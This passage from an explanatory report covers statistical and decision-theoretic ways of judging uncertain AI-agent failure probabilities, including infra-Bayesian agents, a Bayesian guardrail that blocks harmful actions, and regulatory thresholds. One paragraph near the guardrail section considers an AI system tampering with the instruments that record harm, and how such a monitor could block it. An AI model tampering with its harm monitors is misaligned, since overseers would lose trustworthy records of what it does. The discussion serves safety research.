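P(the data lead to a posterior that gives A at least 1 − α) ≥ p

There is always some false claim to which the method will almost certainly give a probability close to 1. The proof takes an interval around the true value that is so small that, for nearly all possible data, the posterior gives it a probability below a small threshold α. The false claim that the true value lies outside the interval then gets a probability above 1 − α. More data don't prevent this, because we can always choose a smaller interval.

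A Bayesian can answer that nobody cares about that claim. Telling people that a failure probability is extremely unlikely to be within a billionth of 0.0003 misleads no one, even if it is. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016), an earlier paper on the theorem, stresses that the theorem proves only that some such claims exist. But operators do care whether the satellites will miss each other, and Martin maintains that many other innocent-looking claims are affected.

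Tests of AI agents also show how a single prior can make a false claim look probable. An agent that fails in 1 use in 500 has an 82% chance of passing 100 tests. If it passes, the posterior under Beta(0.01, 1), the favorable prior from the section on clean tests, gives a 98% probability to the false claim that it fails in at most 1 use in 1,000. The uniform prior can err in the other direction. An agent that fails in 1 use in 10,000 will almost certainly pass 100 tests, and the posterior then gives a 90% probability to the false claim that it fails in more than 1 use in 1,000. A hundred tests are too few to settle whether an agent's failure rate is above 1 in 1,000, but both priors lead to a confident answer.

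The best Bayesian response is that the theorem is about how a method performs for one fixed truth, while a posterior is meant to be right on average over the cases the prior describes. Suppose passing objects are spread evenly over an area many kilometers wide. Among all encounters with a measured miss of zero and an error of 1,000 m, only 1 in 20,000 ends in a collision, as calculated. Poor tracking makes collisions harder to tell apart from the many harmless encounters, but it doesn't reduce the total number of collisions. On this view, the mistake is to use a fixed threshold and stop there, instead of tracking the object better when the measured miss is zero and the error is huge.

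*A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023) concedes much of this. If the prior probabilities are real and part of the model, there is no false confidence. So Balch and colleagues overreach when they conclude that "the frequentists are right and the Bayesians are wrong" about probabilities for fixed but unknown facts. The theorem still matters when a prior is only a default. Satellite operators can check a prior against thousands of past encounters, but developers of a new AI agent have no large population of similar agents to learn the distribution of failure probabilities from.

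### Possibility instead of probability

Martin's alternative keeps the statistical model for the data but gives up the requirement that the probabilities of a claim and its opposite add up to 1. His inferential models assign each possible value of the unknown a degree of possibility between 0 and 1, based on how well it fits the data. The possibility of a claim is the highest degree assigned to any value in the region where the claim is true. The region's size has no effect because the degrees are not added up over it.

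For the satellites, the possibility of a position is the chance that the measurement would be at least as far off as it was if that position were the true one. At a distance d from the measured position, this is exp(−d²/2S²). When the measured miss is zero, a collision has possibility 1, however good or bad the tracking. The nearest position that counts as a safe pass is 10 m away, so a safe pass has possibility exp(−R²/2S²). Subtracting this from 1 gives the lower limit for a collision:

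| Position error | Single probability of a collision | Possibilistic range for a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 11.8% | 11.8% to 100% |
| 1,000 m | 0.005% | 0.005% to 100% |

The lower limits equal the single probabilities. The possibilistic calculation adds an upper limit, which shows that the worse data provide no evidence against a collision.

The method guarantees that if operators treat a collision as ruled out only when its possibility is below 5%, they will overlook at most 5% of real collisions, whatever the quality of the tracking. In this example, they have to move the satellite whenever the measured miss distance is less than 10 m plus about 2.45 times the position error. Under a similar rule from Balch and colleagues, operators draw an uncertainty region around each estimated position and move the satellite if the regions overlap.

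That protection can require a great many maneuvers. With an error of 20 m, operators move the satellite if the measured miss is below 59 m. If passing objects are evenly spread, this means about 35 maneuvers for every real collision. With an error of 1,000 m, the limit is about 2.5 km and the number of maneuvers per collision is about 60,000, which is more than any satellite has fuel for. With the possibilistic range, operators don't mistake poor data for safety, but to decide whether to move, they still need some view of how common collisions are and how burdensome a maneuver is.

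For simple test results, the approach changes little. After 10,000 passed tests, it rules out failure probabilities above about 0.031% at the 5% level, compared with 0.03% from the rule of three. It is more useful where an analyst would otherwise turn limited data into a posterior and use it to calculate the probability of a narrow event. Martin's review assumes no prior information, which he admits is rarely realistic, and points to newer work that allows for partial information. The guarantee also depends on the model of the data, so it fails if the tests are not independent.

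### Scoring a forecast that is a range

Another advantage of precise probabilities is that people can score them. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who reports probability q receives a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 60% expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 60% and 0.25 for reporting 70%. Statisticians call a rule strictly proper when forecasters minimize their expected penalty only by reporting the probability they believe.

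No such rule exists for ranges. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove that if a fixed rule never gives a forecaster a reason to misreport a range, it must give every report the same score. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the reasoning is short:

1. A forecaster who believes "60%" must expect to do at least as well by reporting that as by reporting "0 to 100%".
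2. A forecaster who believes "0 to 100%" must expect to do at least as well by reporting that as by reporting "60%", under every probability in the range, including 60%. So at 60% the two reports have equal expected scores.
3. The expected score of a fixed report follows a straight line as the probability of the event changes. The line for "60%" never rises above the line for "0 to 100%", and it touches that line at 60%, so the two lines are the same.

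The same argument applies to any other report. If the rule never encourages dishonesty, a forecaster can say "0 to 100%" about everything and score as well as an expert.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane published an impossibility theorem of this kind in 2012. Joyce holds that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy, and that they should often be imprecise. In *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) use the theorem to argue that these two views are incompatible.

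Singh and colleagues avoid the theorem by randomizing the score. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is between 50% and 70%. If the user of the forecast always acts on the midpoint, the reports "50% to 70%" and "60%" lead to the same action and the same reward. Instead, after receiving the report, the user picks a random point in the reported range, such as a quarter of the way up. The user acts on the probability at that point, and the forecaster gets a share of the resulting gain. If she judges the outcome by the same point in her own range, she does best by reporting both ends honestly, so that the reported range matches hers at every point.

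This scheme depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the forecaster adopts the user's random choice as her own way of resolving her uncertainty. The second is that the user's best action changes with every small change in probability. Otherwise, different ranges can earn the same reward. A developer who is only deciding whether to release a model therefore could not use the scheme to tell a careful range from a careless one.

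Scoring also gives precise forecasts little advantage when failures are rare. Suppose one assessor puts a system's failure probability at 0.00001 and another at 0.0001. The probability of 10,000 uses without a failure is 90% under the first forecast and 37% under the second, so that result favors the first assessor by only about 2.5 to 1.

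## How should one act on a range of probabilities?

The agent from the worked example fails on between 0.20% and 4.66% of tasks, with a best estimate of 1.66%. Suppose its developers have to decide whether to deploy it. Each task gains 1, and each failure loses 50. If the failure probability is p, deploying the agent has an expected value of 1 − 50p per task, and not deploying it has a value of 0. Deployment breaks even when p is 2%.

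| Failure probability | Expected value of deploying |
|---|---|
| 0.20% | +0.90 |
| 1.66% | +0.17 |
| 4.66% | −1.33 |

Developers who trust the best estimate will deploy. Those who can defend only the range need another rule, and the main candidates disagree.

### Four rules for one choice

| Rule | What it allows | Verdict here |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin expected utility | The option with the highest worst-case expected value | Hold |
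| Hurwicz | The option with the highest weighted mix of worst-case and best-case expected value | Depends on the weight |
| E-admissibility | Every option that is best under at least one distribution in the set | Either |
| Maximality | Every option that no single rival beats under all distributions in the set | Either |

Under maximin, the developers hold, because the worst case is −1.33 for deploying and 0 for holding. The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, puts a weight w on the worst case and 1 − w on the best. Deploying then scores −1.33w + 0.90(1 − w), or 0.90 − 2.23w, which is positive if w is below about 0.40. The weight reflects how cautious the developers want to be and can't be derived from the evidence.

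Levi defended E-admissibility and Walley defended maximality. Deploying is best if the failure probability is 1%, and holding is best if it is 3%, so both rules allow both options. Levi let people break such ties by choosing the remaining option with the least bad worst case, which here is holding.

Maximin, E-admissibility and maximality all exclude an option if a rival has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues note in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. If the set contains only one distribution, all three rules amount to maximizing expected value. In the deployment example, all the rules agree unless the loss from a failure is between about 21 and 500 times the gain. Below that range, deploying is worthwhile even at a failure probability of 4.66%, and above it, deploying isn't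 worthwhile even at 0.20%.

E-admissibility and maximality always agree when there are only two options, but they can disagree when there are three. Suppose the developers could also release the agent for a tenth of the tasks, at an overhead of 0.05, and would learn nothing from doing so. The expected value is 0.1 × (1 − 50p) − 0.05. This is better than holding if p is below 1% and better than full deployment if p is above about 2.1%, so neither alternative is better across the whole range and maximality allows partial release. But partial release is not the best of the three options at any value of p, so E-admissibility excludes it. E-admissibility seems right here, because the developers could instead deploy fully with a probability of one in ten and otherwise hold, which has an expected value 0.05 higher whatever p is.

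Maximin can pick an option that E-admissibility excludes. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. Maximin picks a bet that pays 2.35 however the coin lands. E-admissibility excludes this bet because, for every chance of heads in that range, at least one other bet has a higher expected value. Choosing at random between two of the other bets, with probabilities of 20% and 80%, has an expected payoff of 2.40 whatever the coin's bias.

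Troffaes also points out that E-admissibility and maximality allow fewer options as the evidence improves, while maximin usually picks a single option even in complete ignorance. The first two rules therefore show whether the evidence is enough to decide between the options. In the earlier example, further testing could lower the worst-case failure probability to 1.86%. Deploying would then be worth at least 0.07 per task, and it would be the choice under all four rules.

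### When the worst case rules out everything

If the developers knew nothing about the failure probability, the worst case for deploying would be certain failure, with a value of −49. Under maximin, they would then reject deployment whenever the loss from a failure exceeded the gain, however unlikely failure might be. More testing wouldn't help if the set contained every possible prior, for the reason given in the discussion of conservative Bayesian inference.

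One remedy is to limit which distributions the set may contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal to drop those that made the observed evidence extremely improbable. Suppose the agent passes 10,000 independent tests, and the developers keep only failure probabilities that give this record at least a 5% chance. The highest remaining probability is about 0.03%, the same limit as the rule of three, and the worst-case value of deploying rises from −49 to +0.985. This improvement depends on discarding possibilities that the tests haven't strictly ruled out.

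The paralysis also depends on treating inaction as safe. Suppose people do the same work now, with the same gains and losses, and fail on between 1% and 6% of tasks. Leaving the work to them has a worst-case value of −2, which is worse than the agent's, so maximin favors deploying the agent. Before deciding to hold, the developers should check whether holding is really worth 0.

Worst-case reasoning can also lead to ordinary advice. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) uses the Monty Hall problem as an example. A contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door with no car behind it and offers a switch. Nobody knows which door the host prefers when either of the other two could be opened. A contestant who always switches wins with probability 2/3 whatever the host's preference, so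 switching is both the worst-case plan and the standard solution.

### Paying not to know

By Good's theorem, free information does no harm on average to someone with a single prior. In the deployment example, suppose the developers give a 67.3% chance that the agent fails on 0.20% of tasks and a 32.7% chance that it fails on 4.66%, for an average of 1.66%. Without further information they deploy, with an expected value of 0.17 per task. If a free test could reveal which kind of agent they have, they would deploy only the reliable kind, and the expected value would rise to 0.673 × 0.90, or about 0.61. The test is therefore worth 0.44 per task.

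The theorem holds because the information lets the developers choose the best action in each case. Without it, they have to choose one action for all cases, and the best they can do is choose the one with the highest average result. Choosing the best action in each case never gives a lower average.

The theorem fails for maximin. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, describe two urns with ten marbles each. Ten marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn and draws a marble from it. A player with $1 can keep it or bet it on black, ending up with $4 if the marble is black and nothing if it is white.

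Before the urn is named, the chance of black is exactly one half, so staking the dollar is worth $2 on average. Naming the urn dilates that chance to a range from 0 to 1. The lowest expected value of staking then drops to $0, so a maximin player keeps the $1. That player would have paid almost $1 not to be told which urn it was.

Bradley and Steele consider three claims that can't all be true: paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, imprecise beliefs are permissible, and every plausible decision rule for such beliefs sanctions paying. They prefer a permissive rule, which excludes an option only if a single alternative beats it under every distribution. Under that rule the player may pay to avoid the evidence but never has to, and they argue that no other rule for imprecise beliefs does better. This is a reasonable defense of imprecise beliefs but a less reassuring basis for a safety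 standard, because a developer could refuse a free and relevant test without breaking the rule.

### Reversing a plan

With the urns, a maximin player can also abandon a good plan. Before learning which urn it is, the player can plan to stake the dollar either way. Any black marbles missing from one urn are in the other, so this plan is worth exactly $2 however the marbles are divided, and no other plan guarantees as much. But on learning which urn it is, a maximin player keeps the dollar.

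Grünwald and Halpern explain such reversals by imagining two games against a bookie who picks the distribution. In the first, the bookie divides the marbles before the coin toss determines the urn, so the player should stick to the plan and ignore the name of the urn. In the second, the bookie can arrange the marbles after seeing which urn it is, so keeping the dollar is right. A player who makes the plan for one game but updates as if playing the other will reverse the plan.

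They show that the conflict disappears if the set of distributions is rectangular and every observation is possible. For the urns, a rectangular set would allow any number of black marbles in one urn regardless of the number in the other. The player would then plan from the start to keep the dollar and never change the plan. But the guaranteed value would fall from $2 to $1, because making the set rectangular discards the knowledge that there are ten black marbles in total.

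Players can also bind themselves to the original plan. Developers do something similar when they write down, before an evaluation, which results will lead to release. Writing out every contingency in advance is impractical for an AI system that makes thousands of decisions in a row, so the system needs a way to update that leads to the same choices as the plan.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have been developing such a method, called infra-Bayesianism, since 2020. They wanted a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses don't include the true environment. The strongest guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that the hypotheses do include it, but no agent can hold a complete model of a world that contains itself and other equally complex agents.

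An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be incomplete. For instance, it can specify that every second digit in a sequence is 0 and leave the others open. It then corresponds to the set of all environments that fit this description, and the agent judges a plan by its worst expected value over that set.

To keep later choices consistent with the plan, the agent also keeps track of what the plan would have earned if the observations had been different. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write each member of the set as a pair (λμ, b). Here μ is an ordinary probability distribution over possible histories, λ is a scale factor, and b is an offset. At the start, λ is 1 and b is 0. If f is the payoff that a plan earns in each history, the pair gives the plan the value

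λ × E(f) + b

where E is the average under μ. After the agent observes an event L, the pair changes to

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)f))

The term λμL keeps only the part of the distribution that is compatible with L, without scaling it back up to a total of 1. The term added to b is the expected payoff from the histories that L rules out. A final step rescales every pair in the same way, which leaves the ranking of plans unchanged.

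Suppose the player with the urns planned to stake the dollar in either case and now learns that the marble comes from the first urn. That had a probability of 1/2, so each payoff from here on counts half. The two extreme possibilities are:

| First urn contains | Offset from the second urn | Value if the player stakes | Value if the player keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 black marbles | 0 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 |
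| 10 white marbles | 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 |

The lowest value for staking is 2 and the lowest for keeping is 0.5, so the player stakes the dollar as planned. Without the offset column, the player would again see a worst case of 0 for staking and keep the dollar.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published an equivalent update rule in 1993. Kosoy and Appel's main contribution was to combine it with the theory of learning from repeated interaction. The drawback is that the updated state depends on the payoffs and on what the agent would have done in cases that didn't happen. Two agents with the same evidence but different goals will end up with different offsets, whereas a Bayesian posterior doesn't depend on goals. Keeping the agent consistent with its original set of hypotheses also preserves any mistakes in that set.

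Infra-Bayesian agents can give ordinary prior weights to several incomplete hypotheses, which partly solves the problem of paralysis. Suppose the developers give 95% weight to the hypothesis that the failure probability is at most 1.5%, and 5% to the hypothesis that anything could happen. Deploying scores 0.95 × 0.25 − 0.05 × 49, or about −2.2, so they hold. But if "anything" includes an equally large loss from holding, holding scores −2.45 and they deploy. The second hypothesis cancels out of the comparison only if its worst case is equally bad for every option.

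### Testing the idea on slot machines

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent and tested it on "bandits", simplified slot machines with several arms. When they gave it a single probability distribution, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent, as it should.

In one test, the first arm paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed an average of 0.4. The Bayesian agents could do worse, but only because the researchers gave them priors concentrated on a single corner of the range. The researchers acknowledge that with a uniform prior, the Bayesian agents would also have preferred the second arm.

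The most informative test had two arms, one that paid out 70% of the time and one that paid out 30%. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agents had a prior for how likely a risky world was, while the infra-Bayesian agent treated this as unknown. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with one that knows which world it is in.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
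|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster that the Bayesian agent's prior caused, but in mostly safe worlds its median regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent. The prior also had to be very wrong to cause the disaster. The reported regrets imply that in a risky world, each pull of the trapped arm had a 1% chance of catastrophe, for an expected loss of 10, while in a safe world the arm had an advantage of 0.4. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm gave rewards more often would therefore have avoided the trapped arm once it gave risky worlds a probability of just over 4%.

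The same agent also handled Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box containing $1. The agent followed the best policy, taking only the closed box whenever the predictor was more than 55% accurate. The researchers had told the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it did not need to learn anything.

All these problems have a handful of outcomes and no states to move between. Aryal and colleagues leave larger hypothesis spaces, continuous states and multi-step tasks to future work, so the experiments don't yet show that the method would work for something like a language-model agent.

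### Guarding against the most harmful plausible theory

A Bayesian can be cautious while keeping a single prior. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that checks each action before an AI system takes it. The guardrail has a prior over complete theories of how the world works and updates it by Bayes' theorem. It then uses the highest probability of harm under any theory that is still plausible, rather than an average across theories.

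To find the plausible theories, rank them all by posterior probability. Keep a theory if its own posterior is at least α times the total for that theory and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number. Here is an invented example for one proposed action:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 8% | 2% |
| C | 2% | 30% |

The average probability of harm is 0.85%, so a guardrail that uses the average and has a limit of 1% would allow the action. With α at 0.05, theories A and B are plausible, but theory C is not, because its probability of being true is 2%, which is less than 0.05 times the total of 100%. The bound on the probability of harm is then 2%, so a guardrail that uses the bound with the same limit blocks the action. Lowering α to 0.01 makes theory C plausible too and raises the bound to 30%.

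The guarantee rests on a fact about Bayesian updating. If the true theory has a positive prior probability, the chance that its posterior ever falls below δ times that prior is at most δ. Suppose the true theory starts at 10%, and δ is 5%. With probability at least 95%, its posterior then never falls below 0.5%. If α is below 0.005, the true theory stays among the plausible ones, and the highest probability of harm among them is at least as high as the true one. This holds at every step simultaneously, even if the observations depend on each other. (Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler bound for independent observations, based on the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability, but it holds only after some unknown amount of data.)

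Choosing α is difficult because nobody knows what prior probability the true theory received. The guardrail's guarantee holds only if that probability was above zero, an assumption that infra-Bayesianism tries to do without.

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a ten-armed bandit that explodes when a reward is too high, a setup that imitates a conflict between profit and safety. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features raise the reward. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

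The guardrail blocked almost every action when α was very small, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was near 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged over the theories, but sometimes with less reward and more explosions. Guaranteeing the bound with 95% confidence in this setup would require an α below 0.00005, which makes the guardrail extremely cautious. The bound often held at larger values too, but it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

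With a limit of 10% risk per action, even a guardrail that had the true theory allowed many explosions, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

The approach might also discourage an AI system from tampering with the instruments that record harm. One theory may predict harm itself, while another predicts only what the instruments will record. As long as the instruments work, the two make the same predictions about the data, so both remain plausible if α is small enough. If the first theory also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block tampering before it happens. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to compute the posteriors for realistic theories, how to search for the most harmful plausible one, and how to limit excessive caution.

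### When the average hides the disaster

All the rules so far compare expected values, so they treat a known 1% chance of losing 50 the same as a certain loss of 0.5, although many people would prefer the certain loss. A common alternative is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average result in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%.

Suppose the developers know that their agent fails on exactly 0.20% of tasks, the most favorable end of the range. Failures then make up 4% of the worst 5% of tasks, and the average value of those tasks is 1 − 50 × 0.04, or −1. Developers who judge the agent by this average would still hold it back, because they dislike rare large losses and not because they doubt the probabilities.

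*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of caution. For each new case, the method finds similar cases in the training data and keeps every distribution that fits them nearly as well as the best-fitting one. When there are few similar cases, this set is wide. The method then chooses the prediction with the lowest worst-case expected loss over the set, counting only the part of each loss above a threshold. The researchers choose the threshold that gives the lowest CVaR on separate data.

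The researchers tested the method on medical images that they had corrupted to five degrees of severity. Its CVaR was no higher than that of the other risk-averse methods at every level. Its average loss was slightly higher than theirs on lightly corrupted images and lower on heavily corrupted ones. The researchers note that the method depends on how well the neural network represents similarity between cases, and they have no formal guarantee that the sets contain the true distribution.

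In a simulated driving task, a short route crosses three dangerous cells and ends in a crash about 27% of the time, but it still has a better expected reward than a long detour. The agent has to plan from a fixed record with only a few observations of each dangerous cell. If each cell causes a crash 10% of the time, which would account for the 27%, there is a 35% chance that ten observations of a cell include no crash.

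An agent that maximized expected reward always took the short route. An agent that used CVaR with single best estimates also took it as long as the record contained no crash, because it estimated the danger as zero. The agent that used CVaR with credal sets took the detour however many observations it had and never crashed. The short route was in fact dangerous, so the experiment doesn't measure how much reward an agent would lose by being equally cautious about a route that was uncertain but safe.

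## How should a safety threshold treat an uncertain probability?

Suppose a regulator allows an AI agent to fail on at most 2% of tasks. The agent in the worked example has a best estimate of 1.66% and a worst case of 4.66%, so it meets the limit if the regulator uses the best estimate but not if the regulator uses the worst case. A safety threshold therefore needs to specify how to treat uncertain probabilities.

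### Four rules for a 2% limit

Suppose the assessors also have a probability distribution over the agent's failure probability. They think low values are likeliest, and their density falls in a straight line from its highest point at 0.20% to zero at 4.66%. The regulator could compare the 2% limit with any of these figures:

- the mean, which is 1.69%
- a high percentile, such as the 95th, which is 3.66%
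- the upper probability, 4.66%, which depends only on the range
- the mean plus a safety margin of, say, 0.5 percentage points, which comes to 2.19%

Only the mean is within the limit. Three more invented agents show other ways in which the rules can disagree:

| Agent | What the assessors believe | Mean | 95th percentile | Upper probability | Mean plus 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | Between 0.20% and 4.66% | 1.69%, pass | 3.66%, fail | 4.66%, fail | 2.19%, fail |
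| Well measured | Exactly 1.9% | 1.9%, pass | 1.9%, pass | 1.9%, pass | 2.4%, fail |
| Possible severe flaw | 96% chance of 0.1%, 4% chance of 60% | 2.50%, fail | 0.1%, pass | 60%, fail | 3.00%, fail |
| Small doubt | 99% chance of 0.2%, 1% chance of 3% | 0.23%, pass | 0.2%, pass | 3%, fail | 0.73%, pass |

The mean rule controls the average failure rate across agents. If the regulator approved 100 agents like the one in the worked example, and the assessors' distribution was right, about 36 would be over the limit, but all 100 together would fail on about 1.69% of tasks. That may be acceptable if the harms are small and add up. It's less acceptable if a single bad agent can cause a catastrophe, or if most people use the same agent.

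A percentile rule ignores everything beyond the percentile. A 95% rule passes the agent with a possible severe flaw, because the 4% chance of a 60% failure rate falls within the 5% that the rule ignores.

The upper-probability rule has the opposite fault, because it ignores how likely the bad cases are. It rejects the agent whose safety is in slight doubt and accepts the well-measured one, whose mean failure probability is eight times as high. It also rewards developers who state a narrow range, so someone has to check the ends of that range.

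A fixed margin is the same however precisely an agent has been measured, so it rejects some agents known to be within the limit. The regulator could instead let the margin grow with the uncertainty. For the agent in the worked example, adding two standard deviations to the mean gives 3.79%, which is close to its 95th percentile.

Every rule except the upper-probability one also depends on a prior. Under Beta(0.01, 1), the favorable prior from the section on clean tests, an untested agent has a mean failure probability of 1% and a 95th percentile of 0.6%, so it would meet the 2% limit under three of the four rules.

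### Who has to prove it?

Test results often don't settle whether an agent meets a safety threshold, and the decision then depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose an agent attempts 149 independent tasks, and the developer must show with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below 2%. The agent must pass every task, because an agent with a failure probability of exactly 2% has about a 5% chance of doing so. An agent that fails 1% of the time meets the limit, but it has a 78% chance of failing at least one task and being rejected.

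Now suppose the regulator has to show with the same confidence that the failure probability is above 2%. The regulator can then reject the agent only if it fails at least 7 times. An agent that fails on 4% of tasks, twice the limit, has a 61% chance of staying on the market.

With between 1 and 6 failures, neither side can prove its case, so the side with the burden of proof loses. More testing narrows the range of inconclusive failure rates. With ten times as many tasks, a developer could prove compliance with up to 20 failures, and the agent with a 1% failure probability would do so about 92% of the time. When failure probabilities are too low to test, most results remain inconclusive, and the outcome usually depends on which side has the burden of proof.

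### How nuclear regulators use the mean

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has compared uncertain probabilities with numerical guidelines for decades. A company that wants to change something its plant's license covers, such as how often it tests a valve, can support the request with a probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers list the ways an accident could start, trace each one through the safety systems that would have to fail, and add up the frequencies.

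The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) gives guidelines for how much a change may raise the core damage frequency, meaning how often the reactor core would suffer serious damage:

| Calculated increase per reactor-year | NRC's response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers the change, normally without requiring a figure for the total |
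| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

A second set of guidelines, ten times as strict, covers accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material early on.

Engineers put a distribution on each uncertain input, such as a pump's failure rate, and calculate the distribution of the result. The NRC uses the mean of that distribution for the initial comparison with the threshold, as its staff also intended for the guidelines then in draft (NRC, 1997).

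Engineers have to take care when several parts share an unknown failure probability. Suppose an accident happens only if two identical pumps both fail, and each pump's failure probability is either 1% or 3%, with equal chances. Because the pumps are identical, both have the lower probability or both have the higher one. The accident probability is therefore either 0.01% or 0.09%, with a mean of 0.05%. Multiplying the pumps' mean failure probability of 2% by itself gives 0.04%, which is too low. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects engineers to account for this shared uncertainty unless they can show that it doesn't matter.

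Averaging covers only what the NRC calls parameter uncertainty. The NRC also lists model uncertainty, which concerns how to represent something, such as how operators behave in an emergency or how one cause can disable several components. A third kind, completeness uncertainty, concerns what the analysis leaves out. A draft of an NRC companion guide includes phenomena that nobody has recognized yet in this kind. According to the NRC, analysts cannot handle model or completeness uncertainty as formally as parameter uncertainty.

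For model uncertainty, the company has to look for reasonable alternative assumptions that would make the result worse, and either show that the change still meets the guidelines or explain why the alternatives don't apply. An alternative counts as reasonable if the technical community broadly accepts it and it has at least as sound a technical basis as the original assumption. For completeness uncertainty, the company can extend the analysis, accept a stricter guideline, or argue that the missing parts are too small to matter. It can also design the change so it doesn't affect the parts of the plant the analysis leaves out.

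Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of 1 in 25,000 per year, and its owner wants to test some valves less often. The mean estimate of the increase is 1 in 300,000, which is in the middle band of the guidelines. But if the valves fail together more often than the model assumes, the increase is 1 in 80,000, which is in the top band. Based on the mean alone, the regulator would consider the request. Because of the alternative assumption, the owner has more to explain, and may have to add monitoring or make the change for only some of the valves.

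The NRC therefore combines two of the rules. It uses the mean for uncertainty about numbers. For uncertainty about models, it asks for something close to a guarantee over a set, in this case a short list of assumptions that experts find reasonable. The guidelines themselves also include a safety margin. The NRC says it could in theory allow larger increases in risk, but it chose a stricter policy because of the uncertainties and because new safety issues keep emerging even in a mature industry.

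The company that requests a change must justify its methods and data. The NRC deliberately keeps the boundaries between the bands imprecise, and its staff look more closely as a result approaches a boundary. A good result is never enough on its own, because the plant must also keep several independent layers of protection, and the company must monitor the effects of the change. When the uncertainty is high, the NRC expects the company to introduce the change more slowly and in phases.

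The AI agent in the worked example would pass the NRC's first step because its mean failure probability is below 2%. It would fail the second because raising the chance of direct failure at each working step from 1% to 1.4%, which is well within the range the developers defend, raises the failure probability to 2.07%.

This precedent applies less well to AI. Nuclear engineers know a great deal about pumps and valves, so averaging over their failure rates covers much of the uncertainty. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that such methods assume people can identify most failure modes in advance, which is a poor fit for language models in open-ended use. For AI, much more of the uncertainty is model or completeness uncertainty, the two kinds that the NRC leaves to judgment.

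### What AI thresholds measure

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes the AI thresholds of late 2026 as largely qualitative or based on what a model can do, so most are not probabilities. Some laws set numbers for the size of a harm. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by reference to events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it sets no maximum probability for such an event. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

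The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a rule for uncertain risks. It commits developers of the most advanced models to estimating and modeling systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but doesn't define them. Developers set risk tiers based on model capabilities and may add risk estimates to these tiers. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they have to include a safety margin for uncertainty about the sources of the risk, the assessment, and the safeguards. This resembles adding a margin to the mean, except that each developer chooses the size of the margin and may have no mean to add it to, because the code allows estimates in words as well as numbers.

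Company frameworks also rely on capabilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the risks that fall under the California law and the EU's AI Act. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May, the company said its older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

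Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that threshold. A model reaches it if, given suitable tools and access, it can discover new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human guidance. Reaching the threshold triggers stronger safeguards. The definition does not depend on how likely an attack is.

Anthropic's 2025 policy, which *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes, called for the company to make a case that it had reduced the most relevant risks from misaligned models "to acceptable levels". It is hard to say whether a company has kept such a promise if we don't know what level is acceptable.

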